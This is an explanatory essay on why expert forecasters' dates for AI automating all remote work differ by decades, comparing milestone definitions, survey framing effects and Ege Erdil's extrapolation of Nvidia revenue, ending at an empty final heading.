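# Why expert forecasters disagree about when AI will automate all remote work, and how they adjust their forecasts

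## The disagreement and how to read a timeline forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as the ability to do every job that people now do at a computer. Published timelines differ widely. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, described the range as of April 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in perhaps two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a hundred. Some of the disagreement is between people inside the AI industry and people outside it, but forecasters who have spent years on the same data, and in some cases worked for the same organisation, also differ by decades.

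In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two of them, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could replace an employee who works through a computer. Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu said he was a little more bullish and asked whether the AI had to do everything that people can do remotely or only most of it. "Literally everything", Erdil replied. Besiroglu then said to shade Erdil's predictions "by five years or by 20% or something", meaning earlier, and either adjustment gives a date near 2040.

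Nineteen months later, a different group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become able to take over AI research from humans during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. White-collar work and remote work are nearly the same, so the two forecasts conflict.

### Who the forecasters are

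Erdil and Besiroglu worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel told his audience that he is an angel investor in Mechanize. The founders' commercial interest could bias their forecast towards either earlier or later dates. A date of 2045 is unattractive to investors who want their money back soon, but the belief that today's models still lack important abilities suits a firm that proposes to supply those abilities.

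In a podcast about why they disagreed, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher, said that Erdil's timelines were the longest within Epoch and Barnett's were close to the shortest. Erdil thought it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. Barnett guessed that his timelines were roughly a third as long as Erdil's, and that Amodei's were roughly a third as long as his own. Erdil remembered the same gaps in a written dialogue from November 2023, in which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's timelines were close to Barnett's and Daniel Kokotajlo's were close to Amodei's.

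Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit funded by donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Futures Project*. His colleague Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Brendan Halstead published his own forecasts alongside theirs for the first time in August 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive.

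The AI Futures Project advocates policy as well as making forecasts. In their November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development and then an international agreement, and a nearer date makes that call more pressing. They may well support these measures because of their forecast. The group has also revised its forecast in the direction that makes the call less pressing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. But according to the same document, data support only some of the model's inputs and the rest are intuitive guesses, which a forecaster's interests can influence more easily than measurements. The same caution applies to Mechanize.

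### The milestones, from easier to harder

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder (AC). An AC is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. Engineers might still add something to a team that has both, so people might still write software after AC arrives.

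A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human research team working without AI. Besides coding ability, it needs "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. SAR matters a great deal in the short forecasts because, once it exists, AI can do the work of improving AI.

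Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that would match or beat the best human specialists in "virtually all" kinds of mental work, so it would have to at least match them in law and accounting as well as machine learning.

Erdil dates full automation of remote work to about 2045. This milestone means that AI can do every job a person can do through a computer, at a competitive cost. Whether it is harder to reach than TED-AI is debatable. It looks easier because most remote jobs don't require a top expert. It looks harder because "every job" allows no exceptions, while "virtually all" allows a few, and because an AI that outperforms experts at ten times their salary would count as TED-AI without automating anyone's job. Lifland and colleagues treat the gap as small, since they describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work.

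Automating all labour includes physical work, so it also requires capable robots. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median forecast of 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, though their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

### What a single date leaves out

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over all the possible dates for an event, including "never". The date that people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. When Erdil says 2045, he means that full automation of remote work has an even chance of happening by then, not that he expects it in that year. In his essay, he puts this median about 20 years away and the chance of full automation within 10 years at around 30%.

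Erdil gives a 30% probability to the decade from 2025 to 2035, 20% to 2035 to 2045, and the remaining 50% to everything later. He therefore considers the decade leading up to his median less likely than the one before it, which the median alone doesn't show.

A very simple curve happens to pass through both points. Suppose that in every year in which the event has not yet happened, it has the same chance *h* of happening. The probability that it happens within *t* years is then

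P(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

A median of 20 years requires (1 − *h*)^20 = 0.5, which makes *h* about 3.4% a year. At *t* = 10 the formula gives 29%, almost exactly Erdil's figure. Erdil did not propose this curve, and his arguments about missing abilities would suggest a lower chance in the first few years than it gives. It still illustrates how wide a forecast with a 20-year median can be, with a 16% chance of automation within five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 66.

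The long stretch of late dates is the distribution's right tail. Forecasts of this kind nearly always have one, because a future event can't happen earlier than today, but a missing idea or a shortage of chips can delay it for decades. Even forecasters with short medians have long right tails. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AC arriving. Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, so his median is about two and a half years after his 10% date, while his 90% date is more than forty years after his median.

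Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for AC were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. His median and Lifland's were 26 months apart, but their 10% dates differed by only five months, and most of Kokotajlo's range fell inside Lifland's. They disagreed mainly about what to expect if coding was not automated quickly. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AC would not exist by April 2030, while Lifland gave almost 50%.

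Even Erdil's forecast overlaps with theirs. Automating all remote work includes automating programming, so Lifland's 10% chance of no AC before October 2070 implies at least a 10% chance that remote work will not be fully automated by then, a quarter of a century after Erdil's median. Erdil also gives a 30% chance of full automation by 2035, which is high for such a large change.

The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year, which comes earlier when the right tail is long. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario, gives 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of AI improving AI. Erdil's 2045 is a median, so it is not directly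 comparable with the 2027 in the title.

A forecaster's median for an effect of AI is later than their median for the ability behind it, sometimes much later, because further steps have to happen in between. Barnett's median for AI good enough to drive economic growth of 30% a year was 10 to 15 years, but he was only 70–80% sure that such AI would produce that growth. At 75%, the chance of the growth reaches one half only when the chance of the AI reaches two thirds, since 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.5. His median for the growth was therefore 20 years or slightly more, even though his view of the technology was the same.

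Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had not been consistent about this before. Erdil attaches no such condition to his estimate of 20 years. If a deliberate slowdown has a real chance of happening, the group's unconditional dates would be later than its published ones and closer to Erdil's.

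### Who expects what, and when they said it

Mowshowitz, who shares much of the group's outlook, partly disagrees with the November 2026 forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel, who in 2025 pressed Erdil on his late date, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

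| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AC | Median November 2027 | August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues |
| Halstead | AC | Median January 2029 | August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland | AC | Median January 2030 | August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
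| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median about 20 years away; about 30% within 10 years | April 2025 |
| Besiroglu | Full automation of remote work | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | April 2025, to Patel |

The last column matters as much as the third. In August, the median forecast for AC was January 2030. Less than three months later, the same forecasters expected SAR in 2027, and because SAR is harder than AC, they can no longer hold the August median. The biggest cause of the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Erdil and Besiroglu spoke a year and a half before that report appeared, so some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may reflect evidence they had not seen.

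### Where two forecasts can part

Two forecasters may be giving dates for different milestones. Besiroglu checked which milestone Patel meant before answering him, and his answer depended on it. But forecasters still disagree when they are compared on the same milestone. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots fifteen forecasts, including Erdil's and Besiroglu's, of when AI will automate most purely cognitive labour, and their spread requires an axis that runs to 2046. Its author admits that this shared definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely.

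Forecasters may also extend different trends, or disagree about whether the same trend will speed up or slow down. Patel suggested to Erdil that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, which would allow it to complete month-long tasks by about 2030. Erdil thinks no such trend line leads to full automation. He prefers to extend the AI industry's revenue, and he expects its growth to slow. The AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up as AI takes over AI research. Forecasters who predict a late date may still expect test scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, and it calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

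The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines an all-things-considered forecast as a model's output adjusted by the forecaster's own judgement. In August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, and he listed several things the model leaves out. Besiroglu adjusted another person's date rather than a model's, and he gave Patel no reason for the size of the change.

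## How much of the gap comes from the question asked

Changing only the wording of a question can move an AI forecast by decades. The best evidence comes from the survey behind the 2116 date for automating all occupations. Katja Grace has led it since 2016 at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. For the October 2023 edition, her team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

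### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The team randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of its main question. One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other group forecast "full automation of labour", which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

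The forecast dates for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation have never been close. They should be, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
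| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ so much. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 20% chance of full automation of labour by 2051. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely that a disruption would stop AI progress before mid-century, since a 40% chance of no disruption multiplied by 50% gives 20%.

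Before reaching the main question, the full-automation group also forecast when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that working through examples might have changed people's expectations, and that "occupations" might bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does. The respondents' answers count against the second suggestion, because the largest category of last occupations was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. The order of the questions seems a better explanation, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate has a reason to give a late date. Erdil's phrase "literally everything" also encourages people to think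 of the hardest job.

The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the 69-year gap as a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented. But the review describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. With that definition, a large gap between the two dates would be reasonable.

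The format of the answer also matters, even for the same milestone. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave its probability within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Erdil has answered in both formats, and one simple curve fits both answers, so the format probably does not distort his forecast much.

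Adamczewski pooled the two wordings and the two formats, and combined individual forecasts by taking their median instead of their mean. He got a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date describes few respondents' views. When he fitted a curve to each person's answers on full automation of labour, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

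All these dates are now outdated as forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the 2024 edition of the survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team still includes every version of the questions because earlier answers proved sensitive to the wording.

### A more exact question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the eighth wave, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist.

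Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

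The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

This AGI is harder to build than Erdil's remote worker in one way, because it must outperform nine in ten professionals, which most remote jobs don't require. It is easier in other ways, because it can leave a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to people and can cost five times their wages. At that price, most employers would keep their staff. AGI in LEAP's sense could therefore exist for years before AI automated all remote work. A footnote in the same post gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who applied the 2050 date to that definition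 would think the experts expect faster progress than they do.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it is conditional: it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. To find the overall probability of AGI by some year *t*, multiply by the chance that the condition holds:

P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
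|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the experts' answers imply that AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Their overall probability reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between their conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The superforecasters' overall probability would reach 50% around 2054 if their forecasts are as spread out as the experts'.

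This conversion would be sound for one person's forecast, apart from the straight line between 2050 and 2065. For a group it is only approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 40%, with conditional dates of 2050, 2040 and 2060 respectively. The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. The panelists' overall medians are 2050, the later 2040s and, for the 40% panelist, no date before 2100, so the middle answer is 2050. If the 100% and 40% panelists swapped dates, the group medians would stay the same, but the middle answer would become 2060.

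The LEAP panelists were also forecasting their own agreement, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of them agree that it exists. An impressive system could persuade them too early, but a delay seems more likely, especially as the definition covers every non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available, which adds to the delay because AI companies can use a model internally before they sell it. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's milestones, AC and SAR, are reached once such a system exists inside one company.

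### Dates for AI and dates for the economy

A forecast of economic growth adds more uncertainties, which is why Barnett gave a later date for 30% annual growth than for AI able to produce it. In their podcast, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years for growth above 5%, and Barnett gave 10 to 15 years. These medians also depend on how the economy responds to AI.

In the same conversation, Erdil said that AI able to do any job a person could in principle do remotely was about 30 years away. That was five years before his date for faster growth, and ten years sooner than he had said in the November 2023 dialogue. But in his April 2025 essay, from around the same time as the podcast, he put the full automation of remote work only about 20 years away. The podcast's milestone may be harder, since it includes jobs that people could do remotely but currently don't. He may also have been less careful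 when speaking than when writing. His two answers differ by about ten years, twice the five that Besiroglu suggested taking off.

Economists see an even looser connection between AI's abilities and growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The experts expected significant advances in AI by 2030. According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), growth under the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. That is still well short of 30% a year. Two people can therefore agree about when AI will be able to do most work but disagree by decades about when the economy will grow at 30% a year, or about whether it ever will.

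### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they forecast SAR in 2027. Like LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100, this assumption excludes some of the futures in which AI takes longest, so the forecast looks earlier than an unconditional one. LEAP published the number needed to undo its condition, but to undo the slowdown condition, a forecaster has to judge how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay AI.

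Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows AI down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The assumption added ten percentage points. It is sensible for people who want to know how much time a government has to act, but comparing the result with Erdil's unconditional forecast of 2045 is misleading.

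### The same question, different people

Large disagreements remain when everyone answers the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's employees know more about its models than the public does, but they also have a financial interest in them. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work. This comparison is weaker because the two groups do different work, so they were forecasting different milestones.

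Experts also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on LEAP's first waves, divides the variation in expert forecasts into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the disagreement between people. Everyone answered the same questions, and each source made up roughly half of the total variation.

Sometimes forecasters give a harder milestone an earlier date, so the difference in wording can't explain the gap. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI, which allows exceptions, but the date is about 27 years earlier than the LEAP experts' overall date. Who took part matters more here. Epoch AI describes the participants,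 with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Erdil's date is also about 12 years earlier than the LEAP experts', although his milestone, "literally everything", allows no exceptions. He is a sceptic only compared with people who expect AI to take over research within a year or two.

A large gap also remains between Erdil's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues after allowing for a possible slowdown. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, Erdil's two figures imply about a 9% chance of full automation of remote work before 2028, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for AI able to automate all white-collar work. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown ruled out arrival before 2028, their range would fall to 26–49%, still roughly three to five times Erdil's figure. Erdil's forecast is 19 months older than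 theirs, but the two camps were already far apart when he made it. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028.

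## Extending the revenue trend: how a date near 2045 is reached

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil extended the revenue trend of the chip company Nvidia and found that in seven or eight years it would match the pay of everyone in the world who could do their job from home. He then assumed that growth would slow, which gave him a median about 20 years away, near 2045. The assumed slowdown therefore accounts for more than half of the wait he predicts.

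### Why revenue, and why Nvidia's

Erdil objects to a common argument for short timelines, which points to how much AI has improved in five years and how little seems to be left. He says the argument needs a quantity to extrapolate and a level at which to stop. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and nobody knows how impressive an AI has to seem before it can do most jobs. Labour's share of the US economy is closer to what he wants to predict, but extending its trend gives a timeline of a century or more. He told Patel that extending the trend in the fraction of the economy AI has already automated would give centuries, a forecast he rejects.

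Revenue at least has a natural stopping point, because it can be compared directly with wages, which are also in dollars. Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other data centre owners as well as to AI labs. Nvidia's revenue leaves out the chips that some of those customers now make themselves. Anthropic, for example, has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

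### The $20 trillion threshold

Erdil estimates the world's pay for remote work in five steps:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, a figure he takes from the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020).
3. Multiplying the two gives 27.6% of US GDP, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
4. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so four times that is about $30 trillion.
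5. Most other countries have fewer jobs of this kind, so he lowers the total to $20 trillion.

The last step, which cuts the total by a third, is a judgement. The threshold is also fixed at today's wages. If the world's wage bill grew by 4% a year in dollars, $20 trillion would become about $44 trillion in 20 years, and revenue would have to double once more to reach it.

### Three ways to extend the line

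When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest accounts showed revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), a rate of $157 billion a year. The threshold is 127 times that rate, so revenue would have to double about seven times to reach it (2⁷ = 128).

If revenue doubles every year, the seven doublings needed would take seven years. Erdil's own extrapolation gives seven to eight years, which is why he thinks full automation of remote work within a decade is plausible.

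Erdil also considered linear growth. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue multiplied by four) had grown by roughly $20 billion every quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, adding the remaining $19.8 trillion would take about 250 years. He calls this clearly too pessimistic, because he expects broad automation to raise output and some of that output to pay for more chips.

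His preferred forecast lies between the two: the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling then takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. If *D* is the length of the first doubling, *n* is the number of doublings left and *r* = 1/0.7, the total time is

*T* = *D* + *Dr* + *Dr*² + … + *Dr*^(*n* − 1) = *D*(*r*^*n* − 1)/(*r* − 1)

With *n* = 7 and a first doubling of one year, the seven doublings take 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years. The total is 26 years, and the last doubling takes almost a third of it. The same formula covers straight-line growth, where *r* is 2 because the growth rate halves with each doubling.

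Twenty-six years from January 2025 is early 2051, not 2045. For the formula to give 20 years, either the first doubling must take only nine months or growth must slow by about 25% per doubling instead of 30%. Nvidia's accounts show a doubling time longer than nine months. Revenue in the January 2025 quarter was 78% higher than a year earlier, a doubling time of about 14 months, and revenue for the full financial year was up 114%, a doubling time of about 11 months. With the 30% slowdown, those doubling times give 31 and 24 years. So Erdil's median is a little earlier than his preferred curve implies, though he also has a separate argument for 20 years, based on computation.

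### How much depends on the 30%

Erdil accepts that the 30% affects the date, but he says the multi-decade conclusion does not depend on it, because any slowdown at all would lead to that conclusion. We can test this by using the formula to calculate the years needed for seven doublings, as shown in the table.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | First doubling takes 9 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
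|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 30% | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| 40% | 39 | 52 | 62 |
| 50% | 95 | 127 | 152 |

His claim fails for mild slowdowns. If growth slows by 10% per doubling, the seven-year forecast lengthens by only three years, and even 20% gives 15 years. With a first doubling of one year, growth has to slow by at least a quarter per doubling for the forecast to reach two decades. A 40% slowdown gives 52 years, twice as long as 30% does. Erdil chose 30% as a compromise between no slowdown and the 50% implied by linear growth, and did not derive it from data.

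The threshold also matters much more if growth slows. If revenue doubles every year, halving the threshold from $20 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by one year. On Erdil's curve, it removes the longest doubling, which takes eight and a half years, and shortens the forecast from 26 years to 17.5. His first estimate of the threshold, $30 trillion, would have given about 32 years, so lowering it to $20 trillion to allow for poorer countries shortened the forecast by about six years.

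### The dot-com precedent

Erdil expects a slowdown partly because Nvidia's growth was already falling. Its year-over-year revenue growth fell from 265% in the quarter ending January 2024 to 78% twelve months later. He also cites the history of the internet industry, where by his estimate companies' combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. It is now below $10 trillion, which he counts as at most two more doublings after inflation.

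That count looks slightly low. Revenue of $10 trillion would be 12.5 times the 2000 figure, or 3.6 doublings. Inflation accounts for only about one of those, since US prices have a little less than doubled since 2000. For revenue to have doubled only twice after inflation, it would have to be about $6 trillion today. But the main point still holds, because the doubling time went from one year to roughly ten.

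This precedent is an imperfect guide to AI. Internet revenue grew at full speed for a decade and then slowed about tenfold almost at once, rather than slowing by 30% per doubling, so it supports a sudden break at an unknown date more than a smooth curve. If such a break had come in 2025 and each doubling had then taken ten years, Nvidia would have needed 70 years to reach the threshold. If the break comes after six more yearly doublings, most of the necessary growth will already have happened.

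Internet revenue growth slowed in 2000, when that revenue was equal to about 2% of world output. Nvidia's revenue is now about 0.4%, so if growth in AI chip revenue slowed at the same share, the revenue would first go through two or three more fast doublings. But one industry is too little evidence that this is the right share, and Erdil doesn't expect AI to stall as the internet did. He thinks broad automation will eventually remove the bottlenecks, but only after AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring his date forward by much.

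### What Nvidia's revenue has done since

Nvidia's revenue growth did not slow in the way Erdil expected. The growth rate was still falling in 2025, when Nvidia (2025) reported that revenue for the quarter to October was 62% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) shows that growth then rose to 73% in the quarter to January 2026, when revenue was $68.1 billion, and to 106% by July. In November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres.

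| Quarter ended | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Doublings left to $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | 78% | 7.0 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% | 6.2 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | 5.7 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | 5.4 |

Annualised revenue is now $463 billion. A straight line from January 2025 predicted about $297 billion by now, which was clearly too low. From the same starting point, Erdil's preferred curve predicted $467 billion and yearly doubling predicted $529 billion.

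Erdil's preferred curve matches revenue almost exactly, but only because revenue grew more slowly than the curve in 2025 and faster in 2026, and the two errors cancelled out. The most recent doubling took just under 12 months, while the curve predicted nearly 15. The match also depends on assuming that the first doubling takes one year. Had Erdil started from the 78% growth in the latest quarterly report, his curve would have predicted $404 billion, and even constant growth at 78% would have given only $432 billion.

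A slowdown may still be near. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia's forecasts can be cautious, though. It expected $78 billion for the quarter to April 2026 and took in about $81.5 billion. For the financial year ending in January 2028, it forecasts growth of about 75%, which means revenue would double in 15 months. That would be about 25% longer than the latest doubling took, while on Erdil's curve each doubling takes 43% longer than the last.

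The dates now depend on whether a forecaster keeps Erdil's old curve or restarts it from today's revenue and growth:

| Assumption from October 2026 | Years left | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year | 5.4 | Early 2032 |
| Growth slows by 30% per doubling, starting from a one-year doubling | 13.9 | 2040 |
| Revenue stays on the 2025 curve | 24 | Early 2051 |
| Revenue rises by the same amount each year as in the past year | 83 | About 2110 |

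Restarting the curve moves its date about ten years earlier based on 21 months of data. A forecaster who restarts it after every good year will always predict that growth is about to slow, and will keep moving the date earlier until it does. Keeping the old curve avoids this, but it requires the next doubling to take about 21 months when the last one took 12. The restarted curve is easier to defend on present evidence, and 2040 is also the date Besiroglu's adjustment gave in April 2025.

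### Revenue from AI itself

Revenue growth has been less steady this year at the companies that sell AI models than at Nvidia. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if its recent growth continued. He presented this as a naive extrapolation, and growth soon slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its doubling time therefore rose from a little over two months to more than five, a far sharper slowdown than Erdil's 30%.

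Anthropic gave a more recent figure, an annual run rate of $81 billion for 31 October. As Ehsan explains, the company calculates this by multiplying its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure quickly. The run rate rose by about 14% in October, and Anthropic warned investors that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's revenue has already stopped growing. At the end of November it was about $50 billion annualised, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A weak model and strong competitors explain some of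 the stall, so it is poor evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Still, the two companies' combined run rate is now about $131 billion, well short of the $200 billion that Wiblin thought they were on track to reach by the end of 2026.

Extending Anthropic's revenue instead of Nvidia's changes the date less than Anthropic's growth would suggest. Anthropic's revenue would have to double about eight times to reach $20 trillion. At its October growth rate, it would get there in 2030, but with Erdil's 30% slowdown it would take about 16 years, until around 2043.

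Besiroglu told Patel that he would update "quite a lot" if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion a year. He said $100 billion would not change his view hugely, because he already gave it perhaps a 40% chance. OpenAI's revenue is a tenth of the $500 billion and has not grown in the last two months. If revenue at any AI company counts, Anthropic is much closer. It needs to grow about sixfold, which would take until the end of 2027 at its October pace and until mid-2028 with Erdil's slowdown. Anthropic could therefore reach Besiroglu's figure while its growth slows just as Erdil, his co-founder, expects.

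Erdil was more doubtful that revenue is evidence of ability. In the same exchange he pointed out that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, yet nobody expects oil to transform the economy once some bottleneck is removed. The comparison also weakens his own threshold, because an industry can earn trillions by doing one thing that everybody needs. AI revenue could therefore climb a long way towards $20 trillion while AI still can't do many remote jobs.

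### Whether investors will keep paying

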